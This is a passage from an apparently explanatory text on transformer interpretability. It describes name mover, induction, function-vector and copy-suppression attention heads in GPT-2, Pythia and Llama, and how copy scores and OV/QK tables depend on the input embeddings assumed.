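The second sentence has the same grammar but doesn't indicate who should receive the drink. If the logit difference drops, the head was contributing that information. Every other head stays frozen, so the change can't travel through them, but it can still travel through later MLPs. Path patching therefore measures a slightly broader effect than the direct one through the residual stream alone.

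Only a few heads had a large effect, all of them in the last layers. Replacing the outputs of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues named these three the name mover heads. (Replacing two others, L10H7 and L11H10, increased it, because they lower the logit of the name they attend to.)

The name movers attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59, but this doesn't show what they write. To measure that, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with the name's row of $W_U$. Over 500 samples, the dot product and the attention weight had a correlation above 0.81. They also tested the other name and found that the relationship holds for whichever name a head attends to.

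Those sentences contain names only in their usual roles, so Wang and colleagues used the weights to test whether the heads copy names in general. They computed the copy score with a cut-off of five, starting from the residual stream at each name's position after the first MLP layer. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. To count as copied, a name had to rank in the top five of 50,257 tokens, so the name movers clearly preserve which name it is and not just the fact that it is a name. A high copy score isn't enough to identify a name mover, since a head could have one and never attend to a name from the end of such a sentence. Path patching and the attention weights are needed to check that.

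#### Changing where the heads attend

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the name movers' queries and normally steer attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The name movers then attended to the repeated name, "John", and copied it. The average logit difference went from 3.55 in favour of the right name to 3.16 in favour of the wrong one, although the name movers' weights had not changed.

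The same dependence makes it easy to cause errors in the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, and the model predicted the wrong name over the correct one 23% of the time. They did not fully work out what happens in these cases, though the added sentence does not change the name movers' OV matrices.

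The importance of the name movers is harder to measure than their function, because other heads compensate for much of the loss when the name movers are removed. Removing all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task also varies more between prompts than the averages show. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested the model on 300 such prompts and found an accuracy of 79.7%. It failed on 93.3% of prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 7.5% of the rest. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, which is stricter than the criterion behind Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, where the right name only has to score higher than the other name. They did not examine the name movers, so the cause of the "keys" failures could lie elsewhere.

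### Name movers in other models

GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also has a few heads that strongly affect the logits on this task. Wang and colleagues noted that some of these heads attend to neither name, so they can't simply be copying one.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found more encouraging evidence in the Pythia models, tracing the same task through training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each model, name movers and heads that lower the logit of an attended token together accounted for more than 70% of the effect that reached the logits. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, around when the models learned the task. However, the threshold for including a head was low, requiring only a score above 10% on the relevant test and evidence that removing the head hurt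 the answer.

Individual heads did not remain name movers throughout training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance stayed stable. A copy score therefore describes one saved version of a model, and a head that is a name mover in that version may not be one after more training. L4H6 also shows that a name mover need not be in the last layers, since Pythia-160M has twelve layers.

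How widely contributions to the task are spread across heads depends on the model family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) maps each head's contribution in six models. The contributions are scattered in Pythia at every size and fall in a single band in Qwen2.5. The paper measures contribution and does not test for copying, but its results suggest that only some transformers may have a few clearly separated name movers.

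### What happens when induction heads are removed

If copying heads matter for what a model can do, removing them should hurt. Most of the experiments concern induction heads and in-context learning.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by how much each attends, in repeated random text, to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages and, as a control, did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a narrower intervention, they kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that followed ones similar to the current token.

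In one task, the model decides whether four letters repeat in pairs, as in "X H X H". In another, it decides whether a pair of words belongs to two particular categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The model sees ten examples with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Llama-3-8B, ten examples | Letter pairs | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.3% | 99.4% |
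| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Induction attention blocked in the same heads | 65.3% | 97.3% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Induction attention blocked in the same heads | 58.7% | 82.2% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 98.3% |

Removing about thirty of the model's 1,024 heads leaves it almost unable to do the letter task. Blocking only the induction attention causes most of the same loss in performance, so the effect comes largely from where these heads attend. The word task needs more than literal matching, because the sampling ensured that no example used the same words as the question.

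Crosbie and Shutova did not test whether the heads copy. They argue that attention identifies induction heads well enough, and that heads of little relevance often have high copying scores. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also omits this test, citing earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. When Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order, starting with the weakest copiers, the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first head on. If nearly every head's OV circuit copies to some extent, the QK circuit distinguishes induction heads from other heads.

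#### Heads that write a task

Function-vector heads may account for part of what induction heads seem to do. A function-vector head writes a vector that represents the task in the prompt, such as "give the opposite", rather than any particular word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

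Each head's output was averaged over many prompts for the same task. The head's score was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when this average replaced the head's output on a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers.

The top 2% of heads on this score and the top 2% of induction heads hardly overlap, and in seven of the twelve models they share no heads. But the two scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head is around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so it is easy to remove both kinds at once by accident.

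Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads that were not top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads that were not induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

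The result was different for another common measure, which Olsson and colleagues used in their original work on induction heads. It is how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference between the two effects shrank as models grew.

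The table $M$ describes function-vector heads poorly. Yin and Steinhardt inserted the sum of the top heads' average outputs about a third of the way through the network. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples. The vector works because many later layers process it, and $M$ leaves those layers out. Copy scores alone would therefore give no reason to pick out these heads as important.

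Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after roughly 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none of the induction heads present at the end had earlier behaved like function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

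#### Why the studies disagree

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so some of the performance drop they measured may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. Blocking only the induction attention doesn't rule this out, because such a head might use the same attention pattern for both functions.

The tasks probably matter as well. With the labels "Foo" and "Bar", the answer is always in the prompt, so finding a similar example and copying its label can work. The Hapax model of Sahin and colleagues, which had little training signal for exact repetition, did well on tasks whose answer is missing from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the clearest evidence that in-context learning can depend on induction heads. On synthetic token sequences that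 the model has to learn from the prompt, removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model was severely impaired but stayed above chance, and removing random heads had little effect.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds Yin and Steinhardt's pattern in three more models. It also finds that removing induction heads has a larger effect at later positions in the text. This may be because a longer text offers more to copy. In the paper's two modified models, "grown" and "looped", the effect eventually exceeds that of removing function-vector heads. Both modified models also relied on induction heads more than the baseline did, so how much a model relies on these heads depends on its architecture as well as its size.

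Components other than attention heads also matter. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), zeroing the top induction head of Pythia-70M reduced a score for copying from the prompt by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. The comparison is uneven, since an MLP is a much larger part of the network than one head.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) studies models with a built-in component for copying tokens from the prompt. On a test with repeated random sequences, these models had 4 induction heads at 1.7 billion parameters, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. The models with the built-in component also repeated sequences more accurately over long distances. A network that can copy another way apparently has less use for induction heads, which supports the view that ordinary models use them mainly for copying.

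### Copying from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to base its answer on, but the model sometimes contradicts them. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied whether copying heads contribute to this, using Llama-2-7B-chat and a dataset of answers that people had checked against the documents.

They computed a copying score for each of the model's 1,024 heads from $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Because they thought calculating the eigenvalues would take too much compute, they used the trace of the matrix and a rough bound on where its eigenvalues can lie. They ranked heads partly by the absolute value of the trace. This is a serious weakness, because a head that strongly lowers the logit of the attended token has a large negative trace and ranks as high as a strong copier. The shortcut is also unnecessary, since each head's eigenvalues can be computed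 from a 128 by 128 matrix in this model.

A second score measures how closely the text being written resembles the document passages a head attends to. It was higher for truthful answers than for false ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, so it barely distinguishes copying heads from the rest. Across heads, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the size of this difference between truthful and false answers, and at 0.46 with how well the second score tracked truthfulness. These correlations leave about four-fifths of the variation between heads unexplained.

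Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers and, for comparison, did the same to 32 other heads from the same layers. Scrambling the copying heads increased the prediction error on truthful answers much more. This shows that where those heads attend matters for answers that follow the documents, but it doesn't show what they write. Strengthening the heads' output while weakening the MLPs made answers more truthful, but that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heads.

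Sun and colleagues found that in 77.5% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly, it had attended to the relevant passage. Most of these errors therefore happen somewhere between attending to the passage and producing the final logits. The researchers suggest that other heads may be suppressing what the copying heads write.

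## Later-layer heads that suppress the token they attend to

In the sentence about Mary and John, heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. With the sign of the OV matrix flipped, the copy score was 98% for these heads and 12% for an average head.

These two late heads are puzzling because they make the right answer less likely, even though training adjusts weights to reduce prediction error. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model "hedge", reducing its loss when the name it ranks highest is wrong. They couldn't test this with their sentences, because the name these heads attend to is always the right answer.

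### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary text instead. They used OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and concluded that the head's main role is copy suppression. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", the process has three steps:

1. Earlier layers copy a word from the prompt. Before layer 10, the residual stream at "and" already gives "love" a high logit.
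2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because "love" is what the model is about to predict.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

For example, suppose that "love" has a logit of 3 before the head acts and "war" has 2, and that the "love" column of $M$ contains −4 for "love" and 0 for "war". With an attention weight of 0.5 on "love", the head lowers the logit of "love" to 1, so "war" goes from about 0.37 times as likely as "love" to 2.7 times as likely. If earlier layers had not predicted "love", the head would have attended mostly elsewhere, and the −4 would have had little effect. The table $M$ describes only the third step, so a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to isn't necessarily doing copy suppression.

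McDougall and colleagues therefore looked for all three steps in running text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten it suppressed most. One example is a sentence about millions of Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. Without L10H7, the model leans towards "Adobe" rather than "passwords" as the word after "easy-to-guess".

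The sample comes from the cases where the head is most useful, so the 80% figure doesn't describe its typical behaviour. Over all text, removing the head's direct effect raises the average prediction error by only about 0.01, from about 3.03.

### The OV table of L10H7

McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings to compute a table from the weights. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten lowest in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected in a random table. For 98.86% of tokens, it is in the lowest 5% of the column.

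These figures assume that the head attends to only one token and that the vector there holds information about that token alone, but neither is true in running text. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected every pair of source and destination positions in a sample of OpenWebText where L10H7 gave the source more than 10% of its attention. They converted what the head moved from each source into logits, and in 78.24% of the pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens.

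The agreement between 84.70% and 78.24% is more reassuring because the second figure counts a token each time the head attends to it, rather than once per vocabulary entry.

The tokens that L10H7 does not suppress are mostly function words. The least suppressed include " of", " the", " in", " their" and " this". A random sample of the other exceptions contained few nouns and included words such as " plainly", " utterly" and " Before". Function words make up a large part of English text, so if L10H7 attended to every word in a text, it would suppress a smaller share of them than of the vocabulary.

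### Which tokens the head attends to

The second step concerns the QK circuit. McDougall and colleagues built a table for it by assuming that the residual stream at the destination consists of a single token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token and nothing else. If $E$ is the matrix of effective embeddings, the table is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, E$$

with the predicted token in the rows and the attended token in the columns. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. When the model predicts "love", the head therefore gives "love" a higher attention score than any other token in the vocabulary.

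This result is ambiguous because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The unembedding vector of "love" is also its embedding, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might produce the same diagonal without responding to predictions. To separate the two explanations, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding vectors on the query side with effective embeddings, which represent the current token in this model. The median rank of the diagonal then dropped from 1 to somewhere in the sixties or seventies.

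L3H0, which does attend to earlier copies of the current token, shows the opposite pattern. Its median rank is 2 with effective embeddings as queries and about 1,900 with unembedding vectors. For the name movers, no choice of vectors gave a median rank better than 561. L10H7 responds to predictions more than to the current token, but a rank of 70 out of 50,257 is still near the top, so it must also match the current token to some extent.

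An experiment on the names task supports the same conclusion without relying on the table. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with their contribution from a sentence about unrelated names. L10H7 then attended to the right name only 0.08 more than to the other name, and L11H10 only 0.0006 more. The negative heads' usual preference for the right name depends on the name movers having copied it.

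### Removing everything except copy suppression

The tests so far show that L10H7 performs copy suppression, but they don't show how much else it does. To estimate that, McDougall and colleagues removed the parts of the head's output that copy suppression does not explain and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

Let $v_S$ be the vector that the head writes from source $S$, already multiplied by its attention weight, and let $u_S$ be the unembedding vector of that token. The OV part of the procedure replaces $v_S$ with

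$$\min\!\left(0,\; \frac{v_S \cdot u_S}{\lVert u_S \rVert^2}\right) u_S$$

The OV part of the ablation keeps only the component of each source token's vector that lowers that token's own logit. For "love", it keeps the component that lowers the logit of "love" and discards the rest. The QK part keeps only the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the destination, measured by unembedding the residual stream just before the head. It replaces the vectors from all other source tokens with averages.

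McDougall and colleagues compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ the altered one. It is zero if the two are identical. As a reference, they also measured the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

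$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

where the bars are averages over OpenWebText.

| What the procedure removes | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Sources the model doesn't predict strongly | 95.2% |
| Output other than suppression of the source token | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Ignoring 95% of the source tokens removes less than 5% of L10H7's effect, so the head acts almost entirely on tokens the model already predicts. Most of the loss comes from reducing each source token's contribution to a single direction. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the predictions most, the preserved share of its effect rises to 88.1%.

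### How much weight the 76.9% can bear

The share of L10H7's effect that copy suppression explains depends on the metric. When McDougall and colleagues used prediction error instead of KL divergence, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect. But L10H7 worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, and these changes offset each other in a net figure. When they counted the size of each change regardless of its sign, copy suppression accounted for only 45%.

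KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and the head halves it, the prediction error rises by about 0.7, but the KL divergence barely changes. The procedure removes such cases by design because it keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts, so the metric barely measures what the procedure removes. On the 1% of predictions with the largest changes in error, the preserved share by absolute change was 73.3%. Copy suppression thus describes the head well on the predictions it affects most and much less well on the rest.

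A more serious problem is that the same procedure preserved over 50% of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest share, but a head that does something quite different can still reach 50%, so the 76.9% should be compared with a baseline of at least 50%, not zero.

The procedure also keeps the attention pattern the model computed and only filters the sources. A stricter test would check whether the head's attention comes from the predicted tokens' unembedding vectors. McDougall and colleagues recalculated each source token's attention score using only the part of the residual stream that points along that token's unembedding vector, and left the OV side unchanged. This preserved only 25% of the effect.

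Many of the failures involved proper nouns and other capitalised words. In a second attempt, they used the unembedding vectors of all tokens related to the source token, such as its plural, and fitted a scale and an offset for each vocabulary entry. This raised the figure to 61%. They tested the method on text they had not used for fitting, but its roughly 100,000 fitted numbers make it weaker evidence for a simple mechanism than a method with none. Large errors remained in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that their approximation missed some copy suppression, not that the head had another function.

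In the names task, the part of the name movers' output that is perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector contributes slightly more to L10H7's preference for that name than the parallel part does. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents. The QK table therefore correctly shows which token gets the most attention when the query is a pure prediction, but in the running model the head also uses something else in the query.

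### Suppressing relatives of the attended token

In 42% of the strongly attended pairs from OpenWebText, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues counted two tokens as related if they differ in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, share a root, or are pieces of the same split word. The most suppressed token was related to the source token in 90% of these cases.

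| Attended token | Most suppressed token | Next word in the text |
|---|---|---|
| " prisons" | " prison" | " -" |
| "VR" | " VR" | " reality" |
| "keley" | " Berkeley" | " California" |
| " Wrap" | " wrapping" | " sealing" |

The 42% and the 78.24% appear to come from the same pairs. If they do, the attended token is the most suppressed token in about 36% of pairs, and a relative is the most suppressed in about 38%. A test that required the attended token to rank first would miss more than half of the cases in which L10H7 suppresses the attended token or a relative.

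Similar embeddings explain part of this, just as they explain why a copying head raises relatives. The average cosine similarity between the source and its more strongly suppressed relative was 0.520, which McDougall and colleagues consider too low to be the whole explanation. Indeed, if the head wrote exactly the negative of the source's unembedding vector, a relative with that similarity would lose more than the source only if its own vector were over 1.9 times as long. They did not compare the head with a sign-flipped reference copier, so how much of the effect the head learned remains unclear.

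Suppressing variants of a token as well as the token itself makes sense for a head that corrects copying. An earlier head that copies "prisons" also promotes "prison", and the singular is the more likely mistake after "the biggest private", so suppressing only "prisons" would leave that mistake in place.

### Other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on all heads of GPT-2 medium and found two that stood out. Both were among the three heads that push hardest against the right name in that model. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, they also found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models, whose embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, and in Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, though the effects were weaker in both families. When they projected each head's output onto the unembedding vectors, none of the other heads they examined gave as clean a result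 as L10H7, although several heads in the Llama models had OV matrices with mostly negative eigenvalues.

On the names task, heads in the Llama-2 models did not divide clearly into those that promote the right name and those that suppress it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread each behaviour over more of them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports something similar for questions with several correct answers, where a model has to recall the answers without repeating any. Heads that promoted tokens more often also tended to suppress them more often, and most heads did a moderate amount of both.

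The tests of L10H7 have also explained heads that researchers had described differently. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as induction heads do, but lower its logit instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were suppressing what the induction heads had just copied. They tested for both behaviours across GPT-2, Pythia and other small models. Heads with a positive score on both tests tended to score high on both or low on both, and L10H7 ranked first on each. Some heads passed only one test, so the two behaviours are not always the same.

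Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how the strength of suppression changes with model size. They selected copy-suppressing heads with the OV and QK tests and added up how much these heads reduce the correct name's lead over the other name. The reduction was about 1.1 logits (25% of the final lead) in Pythia-410M, 0.41 logits (9%) in GPT-2 XL and 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B. The Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the most likely reason for the difference between them.

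### Suppressing true statements as well as false ones

A copy-suppressing head can appear to check facts. Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and found that L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer over the false one. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer, the true answer became more common. They called the two heads factual recall heads.

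*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated the experiment on 10,000 prompts for GPT-2. The unmodified model gave the true answer on 412 prompts. Multiplying the attention by five raised this to 5,032 prompts, and multiplying it by ten raised it to 5,274. When the attention was multiplied by a hundred, the model mostly produced neither answer.

The researchers then put the true statement into the prompt instead of the false one. The share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. If the heads recognised falsehoods, strengthening them should have left the answers unchanged. The drop is what we would expect from copy suppression, because the heads suppress whatever the model is about to repeat, true or false.

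The gains on false statements also depended on whether the true answer appeared elsewhere in the prompt. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the true answer. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and on only 23% of the rest. Suppressing the false answer seems to help mainly when the model has another word to copy.

In GPT-2, both heads affected the result for every category of answer, though by different amounts. The corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B were more specialised. L20H18, for example, strongly affected answers that were places or languages but had little effect on organisations. The main directions in a decomposition of its OV matrix corresponded to words about places and languages. Such a head can therefore look like a weak suppressor in an average over the whole vocabulary, even though it strongly suppresses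 a narrow set of tokens.

### Why models might develop such heads

Why training produces heads like L10H7 is an open question. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, one of which is close to Wang and colleagues' idea of hedging. When a model is already nearly certain of a token, becoming more certain reduces the loss very little if the token is right and increases it much more if the token is wrong. For example, raising the probability from 98% to 99% reduces the loss by 0.01 if the token is right, but adds 0.69 if it is wrong, because the probability left for all other tokens is halved. Heads that restrain confident predictions would prevent such increases.

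The measurements fit this theory. Most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 spread them out. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident, and removing L10H7's direct effect makes it slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

The reported shift towards underconfidence contradicts the paper's other measurements, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The evidence for the theory therefore comes from the head-by-head comparison, not from that shift.

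Another theory is that early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely to occur again once they have appeared in a text, and later heads learn to cancel the copies that don't fit. The order of events in training supports this. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that Pythia models go through an early phase in which they prefer the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. At the worst point, after 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time.

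Heads that copy the repeated name were already hurting the model's predictions at that point. L8H9, which lowers that name's logit in the finished model, gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention then and 85% a thousand steps later. Transplanting L8H9's final weights into the early model raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. Across three model sizes, such transplants closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model.

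The paper does not explain why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. The researchers chose these heads by how much worse the model did at giving the right answer without them, not by the OV and QK tests. These heads lower the logit of the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers the logit of the right one.

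Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for the decline of suppression with size. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead is larger after some middle layer than at the output, and later layers remove the excess. In the two largest models, the lead peaks at the output, so there is no excess to remove. Excess and suppression also broadly rise and fall together during training, though Gupta and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

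Suppression can also be useful when there is no earlier mistake to correct. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), small models develop a copying head and a suppressing head that attend to the same tokens. Because the heads work in parallel, the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output. It makes a small adjustment to the copying head's effect, and the model's error rises slightly when the suppressing head is switched off.

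The remaining theory from McDougall and colleagues is that suppressing heads may counteract an effect of shared embeddings. When a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the path that skips every layer raises the logit of the current token, which biases the model toward repeating it immediately. The strongest suppressing heads they found were in models with shared embeddings, but the theory can't explain the ones in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

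All three theories are consistent with function words escaping suppression. These words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 small, which may make confident predictions of them rarer and also weakens the tendency to repeat them immediately. Seeing "of" once also gives little information about whether it will occur again, so there is no reason for an early head to copy it. McDougall and colleagues add that a head's present role may not be the reason it formed. For example, L10H7 may have started to suppress tokens related to the attended token only after it had learned to suppress the attended token itself.

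## What the table assumes about a head's input

Each column of $M$ starts from a token's bare embedding. In a one-layer model without MLPs, that is exactly what a head reads. A head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small reads a vector to which ten attention layers and ten MLPs have already added. One can split the vector at source $j$ into three parts:

$$x_j = W_E t_j + s_j + c_j$$

Here $s_j$ is what the earlier layers would add if no other token were present, and $c_j$ is the rest, which depends on the other tokens in the text. $M$ describes the head's response to $W_E t_j$ alone, so a column can mislead whenever the head gets much of its input from $s_j$ or $c_j$. Summarising the whole table with a score also assumes that every column matters and that one description fits them all.

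### The first MLP layer rewrites the token

McDougall and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small still uses bare embeddings after its first layer. They ran the model on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP added its output. The average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The first MLP's output evidently carries enough information about the token for the later layers.

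The result doesn't rule out later heads that read the bare embedding. The subtraction also blocks the embedding's direct path to the unembedding, which is biased towards repeating the current token. Losing that bias may help the model enough to hide some harm to the heads.

Shared embeddings may explain the first MLP's role. In a model with no layers and a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" equals the logit of "Barack" after "Obama", because both are the dot product of the same two vectors. The model therefore can't learn which word comes first. A larger model with shared embeddings benefits from an early step that turns the vector for "the current token is Barack" into one that differs from the vector for "predict Barack".

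The effective embedding, the first MLP's output for the token alone, takes this step into account. With the effective embeddings as the columns of a matrix $E$, the table becomes

$$M_{\text{eff}} = W_U W_{OV} E$$

McDougall and colleagues use only the first MLP's output, whereas Wang and colleagues computed their copy scores from the whole residual stream after that MLP, which includes the embedding.

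The choice of input can reverse the reading of a head. Suppose the stream has four dimensions, and the embedding and unembedding use only the first two, so that "Barack" is $(1,0,0,0)$ and "Obama" is $(0,1,0,0)$. The first MLP writes the token's identity into the other two dimensions, and the effective embeddings are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. Now take a head that reads the last two dimensions and writes to the first two:

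$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head's table is all zeros with bare embeddings, so the head seems to do nothing, but with effective embeddings the table is the identity and the head copies perfectly. A head that passed along the first two dimensions and ignored the others would give the opposite result.

With effective embeddings, the eigenvalue shortcut still works, using $W_V E W_U W_O$ as the 64 × 64 matrix. The symmetry check for related tokens no longer works, because $W_U E$ need not be symmetric even in a model with shared embeddings. For the same reason, a head that passes its input along unchanged no longer copies automatically, and the reference copier for comparison is $W_U E$.

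The input that suits a model has to be found by experiment. Elhelo and Geva got better results without the first MLP in Llama-3.1 70B. The four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* behaves more like GPT-2 small in at least one case. After "The princess lost", it gives " her" a probability of 0.586, partly because the attention in the last layer moves the information that the subject is female from " princess" to " lost". The first MLP, which responds to the embedding, contributes the most to what that layer reads at " princess". Removing the part of the output weights that wrote this information changed the model's top prediction to " his".

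The token's embedding may also be removed from the residual stream before the head reads it. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons that write roughly the negative of what they read, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$. They suggest that these components may clear space in the residual stream for later layers. With shared embeddings, such a head's table would look like suppression of the attended token, even if the head's main effect were to delete a vector that nothing downstream needs.

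### What later layers add about the same token

The effective embedding includes only the first MLP's response to the token. McDougall and colleagues measured how much attention L10H7 loses when its keys are limited to this embedding. For the 5% of predictions that the head helped most, they took the two tokens in each text with the highest attention weights, excluding the start token. They kept only the part of each token's key input that points along its effective embedding and recalculated the attention. The median change in attention weight was a loss of 0.09, and a quarter of the tokens lost 0.19 or more, in a sample where the average weight was 0.21.

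They next tried a fuller stand-in for the token, the context-free residual state. They ran the model again with every attention weight set to zero except those on the current token and the start token, and took the residual stream just before L10H7. This state includes the responses of all ten earlier MLPs to the token, and using it reduced the median loss of attention to 0.06.

| Input to the head | What it includes | What it leaves out |
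|---|---|---|
| Bare embedding | The token's column of $W_E$ | Everything the layers add |
| Effective embedding | The first MLP's response to the token | Position, later layers, other tokens |
| Context-free residual state | All earlier layers' response to the token, its position and the start token | Other tokens |
| Actual residual stream | Everything | Nothing, but it differs from text to text |

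About two-thirds of the gap remained, presumably mostly because of the other tokens in the text. The experiment covers only the keys, so it doesn't show how far the head's output departs from the table. One could build an OV table from context-free states by running each of the 50,257 tokens through the first ten layers after a start token. This would take little compute, but the table would no longer come from the weights alone.

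### Earlier heads bring in other tokens

The remaining part, $c_j$, exists because earlier heads write at the source position too. Suppose head 1 attends from position $j$ to an earlier position $k$, and head 2, in a later layer, attends from $i$ to $j$. Part of what head 2 writes at $i$ is then

$$A^{(2)}_{ij}\,A^{(1)}_{jk}\;W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}\,x_k$$

Information has moved from $k$ to $i$ in two steps. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the output of one head enters the value vector of another. If head 1 gives $k$ a weight of 0.8 and head 2 gives $j$ a weight of 0.5, the combined weight on $k$ along this route is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

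The pair acts like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, its OV matrix is $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$, and it has its own table, $W_U W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}W_E$. Two heads that each attend to the previous token together attend two tokens back. This may be why Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. They also suggest that virtual heads suit small jobs, such as checking earlier pronouns to tell whether a text is in the first person, because an ordinary head with 64 dimensions is larger than such jobs need.

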